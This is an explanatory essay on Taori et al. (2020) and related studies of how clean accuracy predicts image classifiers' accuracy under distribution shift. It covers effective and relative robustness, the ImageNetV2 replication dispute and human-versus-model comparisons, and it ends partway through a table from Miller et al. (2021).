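# Does higher clean accuracy explain apparent robustness gains? The argument of Taori et al. (2020) and what it means for testing models under faults

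## What does it mean for one model to be more robust than another?

In machine learning, a model's robustness is, roughly, its capacity to keep working when it receives data unlike the data it was built and tested on. Such differences are normal. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of a kitchen robot that has to work in different homes and a self-driving car that has to work in different cities. Researchers usually measure robustness by testing a model on ordinary data and again on altered or unfamiliar data, then comparing the scores. The comparison is not straightforward, because a model can score well on the second test either because it tolerates the change or because it was a better model to begin with.

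### Training, testing and clean accuracy

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples, called its training set, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. For a phone app that names the bird in a photograph, the training set is many bird photographs, each labelled with the correct name. Developers hold back some labelled photographs as a test set. The app never trains on these, so it cannot score well by memorising them, and its score is evidence of how well it will name the birds in photographs that users take later.

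A classifier is a model that sorts its inputs into categories. It is usually scored by its accuracy, the share of test examples it gets right. If the bird app names 900 of 1,000 held-back photographs correctly, its accuracy is 90%. This figure is the app's clean accuracy if the test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs and nobody has tampered with them.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) state the assumption behind using clean accuracy to predict performance: a model with a low error on the test set will do about as well on future examples from the same distribution. A distribution is the whole population of possible examples, together with how often each kind occurs. Clean accuracy does not guarantee similar performance on examples from other distributions.

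### When the data change

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it is later used on. If the bird app learned from photographs of British gardens and a user takes it to Kenya, its accuracy on Kenyan photographs is its accuracy under distribution shift, or shifted accuracy. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for studying such shifts, includes a task in which a tumour detector learns from tissue slides from some hospitals and is tested on slides from another. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, which can make a model less accurate even though the tumours are the same.

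Researchers who want to study shifts can find them or make them. A natural shift comes from real data that nobody has modified, such as the Kenyan photographs. It can be large even when nobody can say exactly what has changed. In a less dramatic example, Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs on which researchers had been testing classifiers for almost a decade. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, using the same photo-sharing site, a similar period of uploads and the same instructions to the people checking labels. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. Chance could not explain the drop, because with 10,000 new images the sampling error on a model's accuracy was at most about one point either way. Part of the drop came from a seemingly minor choice about which photographs to include. Recht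 and colleagues assembled three versions of the test set from the same pool, differing in how readily human annotators had matched each photograph to its label, and average accuracy varied by about 14 points between them.

Researchers make a synthetic shift by altering existing test examples, such as by blurring the bird app's test photographs to imitate a shaky hand. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) wrote programs that apply 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet images, each at five levels of severity. Most of the corruptions have everyday counterparts, such as grain in low light, frost on a lens, fog, and blur from a moving camera. Adversarial examples, in which an attacker computes small alterations to fool a classifier, are also synthetic shifts. Synthetic shifts are useful because researchers control what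 changes. The blurred photographs show the same birds as the originals, so any change in the score comes from the blur.

Input faults need their own category because they corrupt the measurements a model receives without changing the quantity it has to predict. For example, if an outdoor thermometer gets stuck at its midnight reading, a program that predicts the morning temperature from the thermometer's recent readings will go wrong, although the morning temperature itself is unaffected. A cold front is not an input fault, because the thermometer is right and the weather has changed. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) simulate eight input faults, including sensors that drift, get stuck, pick up noise or drop out. They inject each fault into real recordings and leave the future values that the model must predict unchanged.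 Simulated faults like these are also synthetic shifts, but an input fault that occurs because a sensor breaks in service is not.

### Predicting numbers

The thermometer program predicts a number, so its task is regression, not classification. Forecasting is regression in which the model uses past measurements to predict the next ones. In one of the tasks that Windmann and colleagues use, the model receives 96 hours of readings on 12 channels from an air-quality station in Beijing and predicts the level of fine particles over the following six hours. In another, it predicts the power output of a single wind turbine from 65 channels.

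A forecast of 21 degrees on a day that reaches 20 is wrong but useful, so counting right and wrong answers makes little sense here. The usual score is the mean squared error, or MSE. Take the difference between each prediction $\hat{y}_i$ and the true value $y_i$, square it, and average over all $n$ predictions:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2$$

Suppose a program predicts temperatures of 21, 22 and 25 degrees for three hours when the actual temperatures are 20, 22 and 22. The misses are 1, 0 and 3, and their squares are 1, 0 and 9. The mean of the squares, the MSE, is 10/3, or about 3.3. The three-degree miss accounts for nine tenths of the total. A lower MSE is better, and unlike accuracy, which ranges from 0% to 100%, it has no upper limit. A model's clean error is its MSE on ordinary data, and its fault-time error is its MSE when its inputs are faulty.

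### Two models and one puzzle

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) poses a puzzle about two hypothetical classifiers, A and B.

| | Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| Model B | 90% | 76% | 14 points |

On 1,000 images from the shifted test set, B gets 760 right and A gets 750. But the shift lowered B's accuracy by 14 percentage points and A's by only 5. Taori and colleagues want to call A more robust, despite its lower score on the shifted images.

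The same puzzle appears with real models. Hendrycks and Dietterich compared image classifiers from several years of research. AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, mislabelled 43.5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, while ResNet-50, a later network, mislabelled 23.9%. ResNet-50 also did much better on photographs corrupted by effects such as fog and noise, scoring 76.7 on an error scale that sets AlexNet at 100. But when Hendrycks and Dietterich measured how far corruption raised each network's error above its own clean level, they found negligible progress from AlexNet to the ResNets. If anything, the ResNets did slightly worse.

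"More robust" can therefore mean either performing better under the shift, as B does, or losing less performance because of it, as A does. Miller and colleagues list both as natural ways to state the goal of robustness research. A is less sensitive than B, where sensitivity means how much a shift or fault changes a model's outputs or errors, as distinct from how good the model was beforehand.

Published definitions differ on whether robustness means losing little accuracy or having high accuracy under faults. In 1979 the statistician George Box described procedures whose answers are "insensitive to departures" from ideal assumptions. *Assessing Robustness of Machine Learning Models using Covariate Perturbations* (2024) quotes this as probably the earliest definition of model robustness, and it is plainly about losing less. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*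 (2024) cites an international standard for AI that describes robustness as the degree to which a system can "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". This also suggests the first sense, since a system that falls from 90% to 76% has not maintained its level. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) instead treats the central concern as whether performance stays within an acceptable tolerance. If the tolerance is a floor of 76%, B passes and A fails. Hendrycks and Dietterich use both senses within a few pages. They define corruption robustness as plain accuracy on corrupted inputs, then introduce their measure of decline as a "more nuanced" one.

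### Who needs which meaning

Someone choosing a model to deploy mostly needs the one that performs better. A clinic that expects images like those in the shifted test set should take B, which scores 76% on them against A's 75%, even though B loses more accuracy under the shift. If half the clinic's images are ordinary and half are shifted, the case for B is stronger, at 83% overall against 77.5%. Sensitivity to the shift matters mainly when conditions may turn out worse than the test. B leads by only one point on the shifted images, and a harsher version of a shift that has already lowered its accuracy by 14 points could easily erase that lead.

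Low sensitivity alone is not a good reason to choose a model. A bird app that answers "sparrow" to every photograph is useless, even though it scores exactly the same on sharp images as on blurred copies of them.

A researcher who claims that a method makes models less sensitive to shift needs more evidence than higher shifted accuracy. Suppose A is an existing model and B is the same model after a new training procedure intended to make it robust. A paper that reports only shifted accuracy would show an improvement from 75% to 76%. But the procedure also raised clean accuracy by ten points, so the accuracy lost under shift nearly tripled, and the model did not become less sensitive. Taori and colleagues observe that research papers typically offer a higher score on the shifted test set as proof of robustness. Koh and colleagues ask anyone who submits a method to their benchmark to report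 both scores, so that readers can tell a generally better model from one that the shift affects less. Miller and colleagues add that raising clean accuracy is a valid way to do better under shift, but they think a method that does this should be compared with all the other known ways of raising clean accuracy.

### Clean accuracy as a confounder

Taori and colleagues describe clean accuracy in this example as a confounder, a third factor that is associated with both a supposed cause and a supposed effect, and so distorts the apparent link between them. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* uses smoking as an example. People with yellow fingers get cancer more often than other people, but cleaning their fingers would not lower their risk, because smoking causes both the stains and the disease. If we compare smokers only with other smokers, and non-smokers only with other non-smokers, the link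 between yellow fingers and cancer disappears.

An image classifier can have high accuracy on shifted images because it has some special resistance to the shift, or just because its clean accuracy is high. To separate these explanations, we can compare B with ordinary models that also have a clean accuracy of 90%, just as we would compare smokers with smokers. If those models also reach about 76% on the shifted images, B is not unusually robust. If they reach only 70%, B is unusually robust, even if its own accuracy drops a lot under the shift. Taori and colleagues' concept of effective robustness is based on this comparison.

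The term "confounder", borrowed from medical statistics, does not fit perfectly here. *Common mistakes in biostatistics* explains that a confounder lies outside the causal path from treatment to outcome, while a factor on that path is a mediator. If a training method makes a model better at recognising objects in general, and the model does better under shift for that reason, then clean accuracy looks more like a mediator. In that case the method did cause the gain, but not by making the model less sensitive to the shift.

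A model that outperforms another under a shift or a fault may already have been better on clean data. Taori and colleagues studied 204 image classifiers and concluded that in many cases higher clean accuracy could explain the apparent gain in robustness. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) define robustness as consistency across inputs with the same meaning, and report that it rises so closely with performance that measuring it separately may deserve less effort. In forecasting, by contrast, Windmann and colleagues try to separate the two. They cite Taori and colleagues for the warning that a low error under faults may merely reflect a low clean error, and so they divide the error under faults by the clean error. Taori and colleagues did not propose this ratio, and their evidence came from classifiers of photographs, scored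 by accuracy. It remains to be shown that the same confound affects squared errors in sensor forecasts, and that the division removes it.

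## What did Taori et al. measure, and what did they find?

Taori et al. (2020) measured how the accuracy of 78 ordinary ImageNet classifiers under each shift related to their clean accuracy. They then compared other models, many of them built to be robust, with ordinary ones of the same clean accuracy. On most of the natural shifts they tested, the differences in accuracy were small.

### The baseline trend

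Developers trained the 78 "standard" models only on the usual ImageNet training set and did not aim for robustness. The models' clean accuracy ranges from 56.5% for AlexNet to 84.7% for a version of EfficientNet, a much newer network. Each model is a point on a graph with clean accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on the vertical axis. The baseline trend, written β, is a curve through these points, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy expected of a standard model with clean accuracy x.

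Taori and colleagues do not fit the curve to raw percentages. They first convert each accuracy p into its logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An accuracy of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. They then fit a straight line to the converted accuracies,

$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x) = a\,\operatorname{logit}(x) + b,$$

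and convert its predictions back into percentages. Each shift gets its own slope a and intercept b.

The logit conversion stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Going from 98% to 99% accuracy halves a model's errors and counts for about 17 times as much on the logit scale as going from 60% to 61%. Taori and colleagues chose this scale because it gave the best straight-line fits, not for a theoretical reason. Fitting a line on this scale also keeps every predicted accuracy between 0% and 100%, which a straight line through raw percentages might not.

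Some shifted test sets cover only part of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For those, Taori and colleagues compute clean accuracy on the original test images from the same classes, so both scores are for the same task.

### Effective robustness and relative robustness

A model's effective robustness, ρ, is its height above the baseline trend. If acc₁ is a model's clean accuracy and acc₂ its shifted accuracy, then for a model f

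$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

A model on the trend has a ρ of zero. A positive ρ means a model does better under the shift than expected from its clean accuracy.

Suppose the trend is logit β(x) = logit(x) − 0.5, where the 0.5 is invented for illustration. Subtracting 0.5 from a logit multiplies the odds by about 0.61. For the two hypothetical models from the previous section, Model A's clean accuracy of 80% gives odds of 4, which fall to 2.43, or an accuracy of 70.8%. Model B's 90% gives odds of 9, which fall to 5.46, or 84.5%.

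| | Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy the trend predicts | Actual shifted accuracy | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 70.8% | 75% | +4.2 points |
| Model B | 90% | 84.5% | 76% | −8.5 points |

A does better than an ordinary model with the same clean accuracy, and B does much worse. A also loses fewer points than B, but ρ depends on how many points an ordinary model would lose as well as on the loss itself. Under this trend, an ordinary model loses 9.2 points at A's clean accuracy and only 5.5 at B's, so two models could lose the same number of points and have quite different values of ρ.

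Relative robustness, τ, compares a modified model with the one it came from. Researchers call a change meant to make a model robust, such as a new training procedure, a robustness intervention. If f′ is the model after the intervention and f the model before it, then

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f).$$

If B was made by applying an intervention to A, B's τ is 76 − 75 = +1 point. The intervention slightly improved accuracy on the shifted images, even though B is far below the trend. If B was developed separately, it has no τ with respect to A.

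Taori and colleagues want a useful intervention to have both a positive ρ and a positive τ, because neither measure is enough by itself. A procedure can get a positive τ just by raising clean accuracy, and a very inaccurate model can have a high ρ. For example, they tested a ResNet-50 trained on images blurred to look out of focus. Its clean accuracy is 31.9%, against 76.1% for a similar network with ordinary training, yet its ρ on ImageNetV2, the new test set from Recht and colleagues, is +1.3 points. The most accurate model in the study has a clean accuracy of 88.3% and a ρ of +1.1 points, so ranking by ρ alone would put the blur-trained network ahead of it.

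### The models and the tests

Taori et al. tested 204 models under 213 conditions, producing about a billion predictions. They count 78 standard models, 86 with a robustness intervention and 30 trained on substantially more data than the standard training set, but these figures add up to only 194. The paper's list of models labels 88 as standard, which would bring the total to 204. Ten of those 88 are plain ResNet-50s listed without an outside source, eight of them trained on cut-down versions of ImageNet, and leaving them out would give 78.

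Most of the 213 conditions are synthetic, and seven are natural shifts. The synthetic conditions include 38 kinds of image corruption (many at five levels of severity), a version of ImageNet redrawn in artistic styles, and four adversarial attacks.

| Natural shift | What the test set contains | Fit of the trend (r²) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs gathered by ImageNet's procedure | 1.00 |
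| ObjectNet | Objects in varied scenes, from 113 ImageNet classes | 0.95 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | Video frames in 30 broad classes | 0.95 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | YouTube frames in 24 broad classes | 0.83 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst frame | The same videos, scored on the worst of several similar frames | not stated |
| YTBB-Robust, worst frame | The same videos, scored on the worst of several similar frames | not stated |
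| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 had mislabelled | bent line |

The r² in the last column is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the straight line accounts for. A value of 1 would mean that every point lies on the line, and the value for ImageNetV2 rounds to 1. The fit is looser for the single YouTube frames. Taori and colleagues suspect this is because the video categories do not match ImageNet's well and the video test sets are small, with 2,530 images in the YouTube set and 1,109 in the other video set.

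The standard models follow the ImageNetV2 trend line closely. They lie between about 0.9 points below it and 1.0 above it, even though their clean accuracies span 28 points. AlexNet has a ρ of −0.3, and the most accurate standard EfficientNet has a ρ of +0.1. Years of work on network design had made classifiers far more accurate on both test sets, but they stayed close to the same line.

Many models with a robustness intervention sit just as close to the trend line. AugMix, which trains a network on mixtures of distorted images, left a ResNet-50 with a ρ of −0.5. DeepAugment, which distorts training images by passing them through another network with altered weights, gave +0.7. Both values are small compared with the 11 to 14 points that models typically lose on ImageNetV2. The evidence is strong that when one model beats another on this shift, the reason is nearly always its higher clean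 accuracy.

Djolonga, Yung and colleagues at Google reached a similar result at the same time. In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, they tested 39 models on 23 measures of robustness, which covered synthetic corruptions as well as natural shifts. Clean accuracy explained 75.2% of the variance in the scores, leaving about a quarter unexplained. The rank correlation with ImageNet accuracy, which is 1 when two tests put the models in exactly the same order, was 0.99 for ImageNetV2 and 0.84 for ObjectNet. Clean accuracy predicts ImageNetV2 accuracy best, so the r² for ImageNetV2 should not be taken as typical of the other tests.

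### Training on more data

Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, those that most clearly beat the trend were trained on more data. Taori and colleagues report a ρ on ImageNetV2 of 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000, and about 1.5 points for networks trained on a billion Instagram images. The most accurate model, EfficientNet-L2 with a self-training method called Noisy Student, was trained partly on 300 million unlabelled images from a private Google collection, and its ρ was 1.1 points. No standard model in this range of accuracy is more than about 0.5 points above the trend, so these gains are probably real, but they are small. For the Noisy Student model, the trend predicts a loss of 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, and the actual loss was 7.5.

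Training on extra data did not always put a model above the trend. A ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million Google images has a ρ of −0.23. Google's five Big Transfer models, trained on a larger ImageNet collection of nearly 22,000 classes, lie 0.3 to 1.4 points below the trend. An older and much less accurate network trained on that larger collection lies 1.8 points above the trend.

Existing models differ in many ways besides their training data, so Taori et al. also trained models themselves while varying the data. They cut the ImageNet training set to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 of its size and trained a ResNet-50 on each subset. The smaller subsets produced less accurate models, but all of them stayed on the ImageNetV2 trend. In a second experiment, they reduced the variety of the data by training on 500, 250 or 125 classes, and tested every model on the same 125. This again changed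 accuracy but not ρ.

More images of the same kind therefore raised accuracy without raising effective robustness, at least for training sets smaller than the standard one. Taori et al. suggest two reasons why much larger datasets might behave differently. First, the experiments used random subsets of images and classes from one source, so they could not reproduce the differences between ImageNet and Instagram. Second, more data may begin to improve effective robustness only once clean accuracy is near its maximum.

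Taori et al. describe the finding as a benefit of more "diverse" data, which is plausible, but their experiments do not establish it. No experiment added diverse images to a fixed training set while keeping the network and training method the same. The contents of the dataset also cannot be the whole explanation, because one model trained on the 300 million Google images is above the trend and another is slightly below it.

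Djolonga and colleagues varied the amount of training data while keeping the network fixed. When they trained a large ResNet on 13 million images instead of 1 million, and for ten times as many steps, its errors fell by 32% on ImageNetV2 and by 25% on ObjectNet. These are large improvements in practice, but they measure only raw error on the shifted images, so we can't tell how much of the gain came with higher clean accuracy.

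### Where interventions did move models off the trend

The video tests showed the clearest difference between ρ and τ. Taori et al. used sets of neighbouring frames that look nearly identical to a person. They measured each model's accuracy on one central frame per set, then tested it on up to 20 similar frames around that one and counted it as wrong if it got any of them wrong. Accuracy on the central frames serves as the clean accuracy here, and the trend predicts a model's worst-frame accuracy from it.

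Adversarially trained models did well by this standard. Developers train these models by repeatedly altering the training images in the ways most likely to fool them, so that they learn to give consistent answers when an image changes slightly. Their average ρ was 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust, so training against computed attacks also made them more robust to the small changes between real video frames.

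Adversarial training had also made the models less accurate overall. Taori and colleagues compared adversarially trained ResNet-50s with an ordinary ResNet-50 and found an average τ of −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust. The ordinary network lost more accuracy between the central frame and the worst one, but it was so much more accurate on the central frame that it remained more accurate on the worst. It is therefore the better choice for someone who needs correct labels on those videos. Among the models trained on extra data, only Noisy Student combined high accuracy with a substantial ρ on both tests, at 2.4 and 7.4 points respectively.

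A few interventions raised both measures on the single YouTube frames. A ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images had a ρ of 5.4 points and a τ of 6.3, and one trained on greyscale images had a ρ of 6.9 and a τ of 1.8. Taori and colleagues could not explain why. The benefit did not extend to every natural shift, since the JPEG-trained network had a ρ of −0.2 on ImageNetV2. The baseline trend is least reliable on the YouTube frames, so I would put little weight on the exact values of ρ there. The values of τ do not depend on the trend, and they are also positive.

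On ImageNet-A, which contains only web photographs that a ResNet-50 mislabelled, the relationship with clean accuracy bends sharply. Models less accurate than a ResNet-50 score close to chance, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. Among more accurate models, each extra point of clean accuracy comes with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues fitted two lines that meet at the ResNet-50's accuracy, and found that robustness interventions made little difference once they allowed for the bend.

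The bend comes from how the makers selected the images. They chose photographs that one particular network misclassifies, and a somewhat better network does not make all the same mistakes. The same thing had happened with SWAG, a test of common-sense reasoning in text whose makers filtered out questions that existing models could answer. When SWAG appeared, the best model scored 59%, against 85% for a human expert. Two months later a new language model, BERT, scored 86%. A large initial drop on such a test is therefore weak evidence of a lasting problem.

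ImageNet-R is the most serious exception to the claim that interventions rarely help. It contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. Taori et al. tested 196 models under 211 conditions for the first version of their paper, in July 2020, but ImageNet-R appeared too late to be among its seven natural shifts. By September they had added it, along with several new models.

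Some models trained on extra data did extremely well on the renditions, with ρ as high as 29.1 points. These results are hard to interpret because the Instagram training data may contain many paintings and drawings, in which case renditions were not really new to the models trained on it.

The results for models trained only on ImageNet do not have this problem. DeepAugment combined with AugMix had a ρ of 11.2 points. AdvProp, which adds adversarial examples to the training images, had the highest accuracy of any model without extra data, 57.8%, and a ρ of 7.5. An adversarially trained network with added components to remove noise had a ρ of 22.7 and a τ of 5.7. This last result seems to conflict with the statement, which remained in the final paper, that no model achieves both large effective and large relative robustness.

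Interventions did almost nothing on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, which contain newly collected photographs of ordinary objects, but some helped a great deal on ImageNet-R, which contains renditions. Taori et al. stated more broadly that interventions offer little to no improvement on the natural shifts then available. That statement fits ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet much better than it fits ImageNet-R.

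### Does synthetic robustness carry over to natural shifts?

Synthetic shifts are easy to make, so they would be useful for testing if they predicted how models handle natural ones. To check, Taori and colleagues computed each model's ρ for a synthetic shift and for ImageNetV2, then measured the correlation between the two values. They excluded the standard models, whose ρ is near zero on both shifts by construction. The correlation coefficient r runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship.

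Robustness to image corruptions was weakly correlated with robustness to ImageNetV2. Using accuracy averaged over all the corruptions, r was 0.24, which means that one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. Several models were far above the trend on corrupted images but right on it for ImageNetV2. For robustness to adversarial attacks, the correlation with robustness to ImageNetV2 was −0.05.

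Nearly all models are within two points of the ImageNetV2 trend, so there was little variation to explain. When the true differences are that small, measurement error makes up more of the spread and pulls any correlation towards zero. The weak correlation shows that interventions that work on corruptions did not help on ImageNetV2, but not that synthetic and natural robustness are unrelated in general.

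The correlation between synthetic and natural robustness also varied across the other natural shifts. Robustness to corruptions correlated with robustness on single video frames, with an r of 0.61 for ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.52 for YTBB-Robust. For adversarial attacks and the worst-frame tests, r was as high as 0.84. On ImageNet-R, corruption robustness predicted natural robustness fairly well among models with interventions other than adversarial training (r = 0.76). On ObjectNet, its correlation with natural robustness was about zero.

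Training against a synthetic shift may not help with a natural one, even when robustness to the two is well correlated. Changes in brightness and colour saturation were the individual corruptions that best predicted ρ on ImageNetV2, with an r of about 0.55. Taori et al. had ResNet-50s trained on these two corruptions, and both models lay slightly below the ImageNetV2 trend.

The saturation-trained network lost only 1 point when the colours changed, while an ordinary network lost 12. On video it lost 18 points and the ordinary network lost 19, so its near-immunity to the synthetic change gave it almost no advantage on real footage. Yet an earlier study by Gu and colleagues had found correlations of nearly 0.95 between models' accuracy on altered colours and their robustness on video. Taori and colleagues found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.5 after allowing for clean accuracy. They argue that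 clean accuracy confounded the earlier result by raising both scores. They add that the results may also differ because the two studies prepared their video frames differently. The comparison therefore cannot settle how much of the earlier correlation was due to clean accuracy.

### Doubts about the curve and the parent model

The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. One reviewer agreed that robustness measures should control for accuracy but doubted that the best way to do it was to fit a curve to the scores of so many models, which seemed "rather cumbersome". The reviewer also noted that Taori et al. used a bent line instead of a straight one for ImageNet-A, and asked what a researcher should do if a future test set fitted neither.

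This is a fair objection, because the accuracy of ρ depends on how well the curve fits. If the true relationship is curved, a straight line will make some ordinary models appear to have positive effective robustness and others negative, purely because of their clean accuracy. Another reviewer agreed but did not think the problem invalidated the method. The line predicted well on every test set except ImageNet-A, where the bend was informative, and researchers who introduce a new test set can be expected to look at their data before fitting a line. A bad fit might even help identify an interesting new benchmark.

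Taori et al. also concede that the baseline for other shifts may follow a different trend, and may depend on properties besides clean accuracy, such as the network's design. The definition of ρ still works if the trend isn't a straight line on a logit scale, but it requires a set of ordinary models large and varied enough to reveal the trend. Such a set is hard to get in fields that don't have dozens of ready-made models to download.

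The doubting reviewer also asked how to choose the parent model for τ. The choice is obvious when a researcher takes a ResNet-50 and changes only its training data, but not when the intervention is a new network design, which has no earlier version. A researcher could then make τ look large by picking a weak parent. The detailed comparisons in the paper avoid this problem by using only variants of the ResNet-50, with the plain ResNet-50 as the parent, but the paper gives no general rule. For a new design, ρ is still meaningful, but τ is meaningful only after someone has justified the choice of parent.

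A third reviewer thought ImageNet was too carefully curated to support claims about natural variation, and wanted a wider range of datasets. The additions during the review did not address this concern, because ImageNet-R also uses ImageNet's classes. All the results come from models available in 2020 sorting photographs and other pictures into ImageNet categories.

### Is ImageNetV2 really a shift?

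The sharpest dispute was about ImageNetV2, the study's main example. The most enthusiastic NeurIPS reviewer objected that almost all of the accuracy drop on this test set came from subtle effects of how its makers built it. If so, ImageNetV2 might be a poor example of a natural shift, even though it had the best-fitting trend.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) raised the objection in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. ImageNetV2's makers had tried to choose new photographs that were as easy to recognise as the old ones. They judged this by selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who agree that a photograph shows the object named in its label. If 70% of workers had accepted an old photograph of a goldfish, for example, the makers looked for a new goldfish photograph with about the same score.

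Each score came from only about ten workers, so it was noisy. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the effect with a mix of fair coins and coins rigged to always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will land heads each time and look rigged, but it will almost certainly land tails at least once in the next ten flips. The candidate photographs for ImageNetV2 came from a pool that was probably harder to recognise on average than ImageNet, because ImageNet's makers had already discarded unclear images. Some candidates matched the old photographs only because their scores happened to come out too high.

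To test this, Engstrom and colleagues showed both sets of photographs to 40 new workers per image. ImageNetV2 had looked slightly easier than ImageNet in the original measurements, with an average selection frequency of 73% against 71%, but it was harder in the new ones, at 80.7% against 85.2%. They then estimated how models would have scored if the two sets had truly matched. The average drop shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6, give or take 1.5. A simpler correction left a drop of 5.7 points and an intermediate one left 4.6, so the size of the remaining drop depends on the statistical method. By all three estimates, harder photographs account for at least half of the original drop.

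This changes the explanation of the drop more than it changes the argument about clean accuracy. After the correction, the models' scores on the two test sets still fell on a straight line, but the slope was 1.01 instead of 1.13. Each point gained on ImageNet therefore corresponded to a gain of about one point on the corrected test set, compared with slightly more before the correction. Since ρ is a model's distance from the line, not the size of its drop, a correction that moves all the models together does not change ρ. Engstrom and colleagues did not recompute ρ for individual models, so we do not know how closely this holds for each one.

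The reply to the reviewer relied on a comparison with people. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) had five people learn ImageNet's 1,000 classes and then label 1,000 photographs from the original test set and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, shuffled together. The usual scoring accepts only one label per photograph, but about a fifth of ImageNet photographs have more than one correct label (a picture of a desk may also show a laptop and a mug). Three of the labellers therefore first spent three months reviewing the predictions of 72 models and marking every acceptable answer.

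With this fairer scoring, every model still lost between 5 and 8 points on ImageNetV2. No person's score changed by more than 1 point. The comparison is most telling between a person and a model that were equally good on the original photographs:

| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 points |
| Best model, trained on a billion Instagram images | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 points |
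| Human D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 0.9 points |
| Human A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 points |

Human D and the best model have almost the same clean accuracy, so clean accuracy cannot explain why Human D scored 5 points higher on ImageNetV2. Calculating ρ involves the same kind of comparison, but with a robust model instead of a person. Human A had much lower clean accuracy than the best model and still scored higher than it on ImageNetV2.

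The experiment has some weaknesses. The five labellers were anonymised co-authors of the paper, and three of them had seen the test images months earlier while reviewing labels. The scores of the other two, who had not seen the images, did not change either. With only 1,000 photographs from each set, a person's true loss of accuracy could be a point or two larger than measured. The human comparison also shares three authors, Vaishaal Shankar, Benjamin Recht and Ludwig Schmidt, with both the ImageNetV2 paper and the study under review.

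The two findings can both be true. Selection frequency measures how readily crowd workers accept a label while looking through a grid of 48 pictures. Shankar and colleagues' labellers had weeks of training, a written guide to the classes and as much time as they wanted, and they took a median of 26 seconds per image. Photographs that are a little harder for hurried crowd workers may be no harder for these labellers. On this reading, ImageNetV2 contains harder photographs, as Engstrom and colleagues found, and the models of 2020 were more sensitive to the extra difficulty than careful people were.

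The reviewer had not known of the human comparison, and wrote after a quick read that it changed their view of the ImageNetV2 gap. They still thought ObjectNet should have been the main example, because its makers designed it very differently and its scores agree least with other benchmarks. Taori and colleagues kept ImageNetV2 first in the published paper. Readers who share the reviewer's doubts can rely on the ObjectNet result instead. The trend there is looser, with an r² of 0.95, but still accounts for most of the differences between models.

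## How widely does clean accuracy predict accuracy under shift?

Effective robustness is a model's distance from the baseline trend, so it is informative only where ordinary models follow a trend. Taori et al. found such trends among ImageNet classifiers. Miller et al. (2021) looked for them in other tasks, training more than 3,000 models and running about 100,000 evaluations. On several datasets, accuracy under shift tracked clean accuracy as closely as it does on ImageNetV2, but on a few there was hardly any trend.

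### The line beyond ImageNet

Miller and colleagues trained many models on the same data, tested each on a clean and a shifted test set, and plotted one accuracy against the other. They converted accuracies to probits, which work much like the logits of the 2020 study. The probit of an accuracy p is

$$\operatorname{probit}(p) = \Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84.1% has a probit of 1, and 97.7% has a probit of 2. On ImageNetV2, a straight line through raw accuracies has an R² of 0.98, and either conversion raises it to 1.0 after rounding.

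Many of the models learned from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and ships.

| Training data | Shifted test set | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2: new photographs, gathered by nearly the same procedure | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10: the same classes, with photographs from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The original test photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
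| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| YCB-Objects: computer-drawn household objects | The same objects in different lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| FMoW-WILDS: satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam-WILDS: photographs from wildlife cameras | Photographs from other cameras | 66, pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| iWildCam-WILDS | Photographs from other cameras | 63, trained from scratch | 0.536 |

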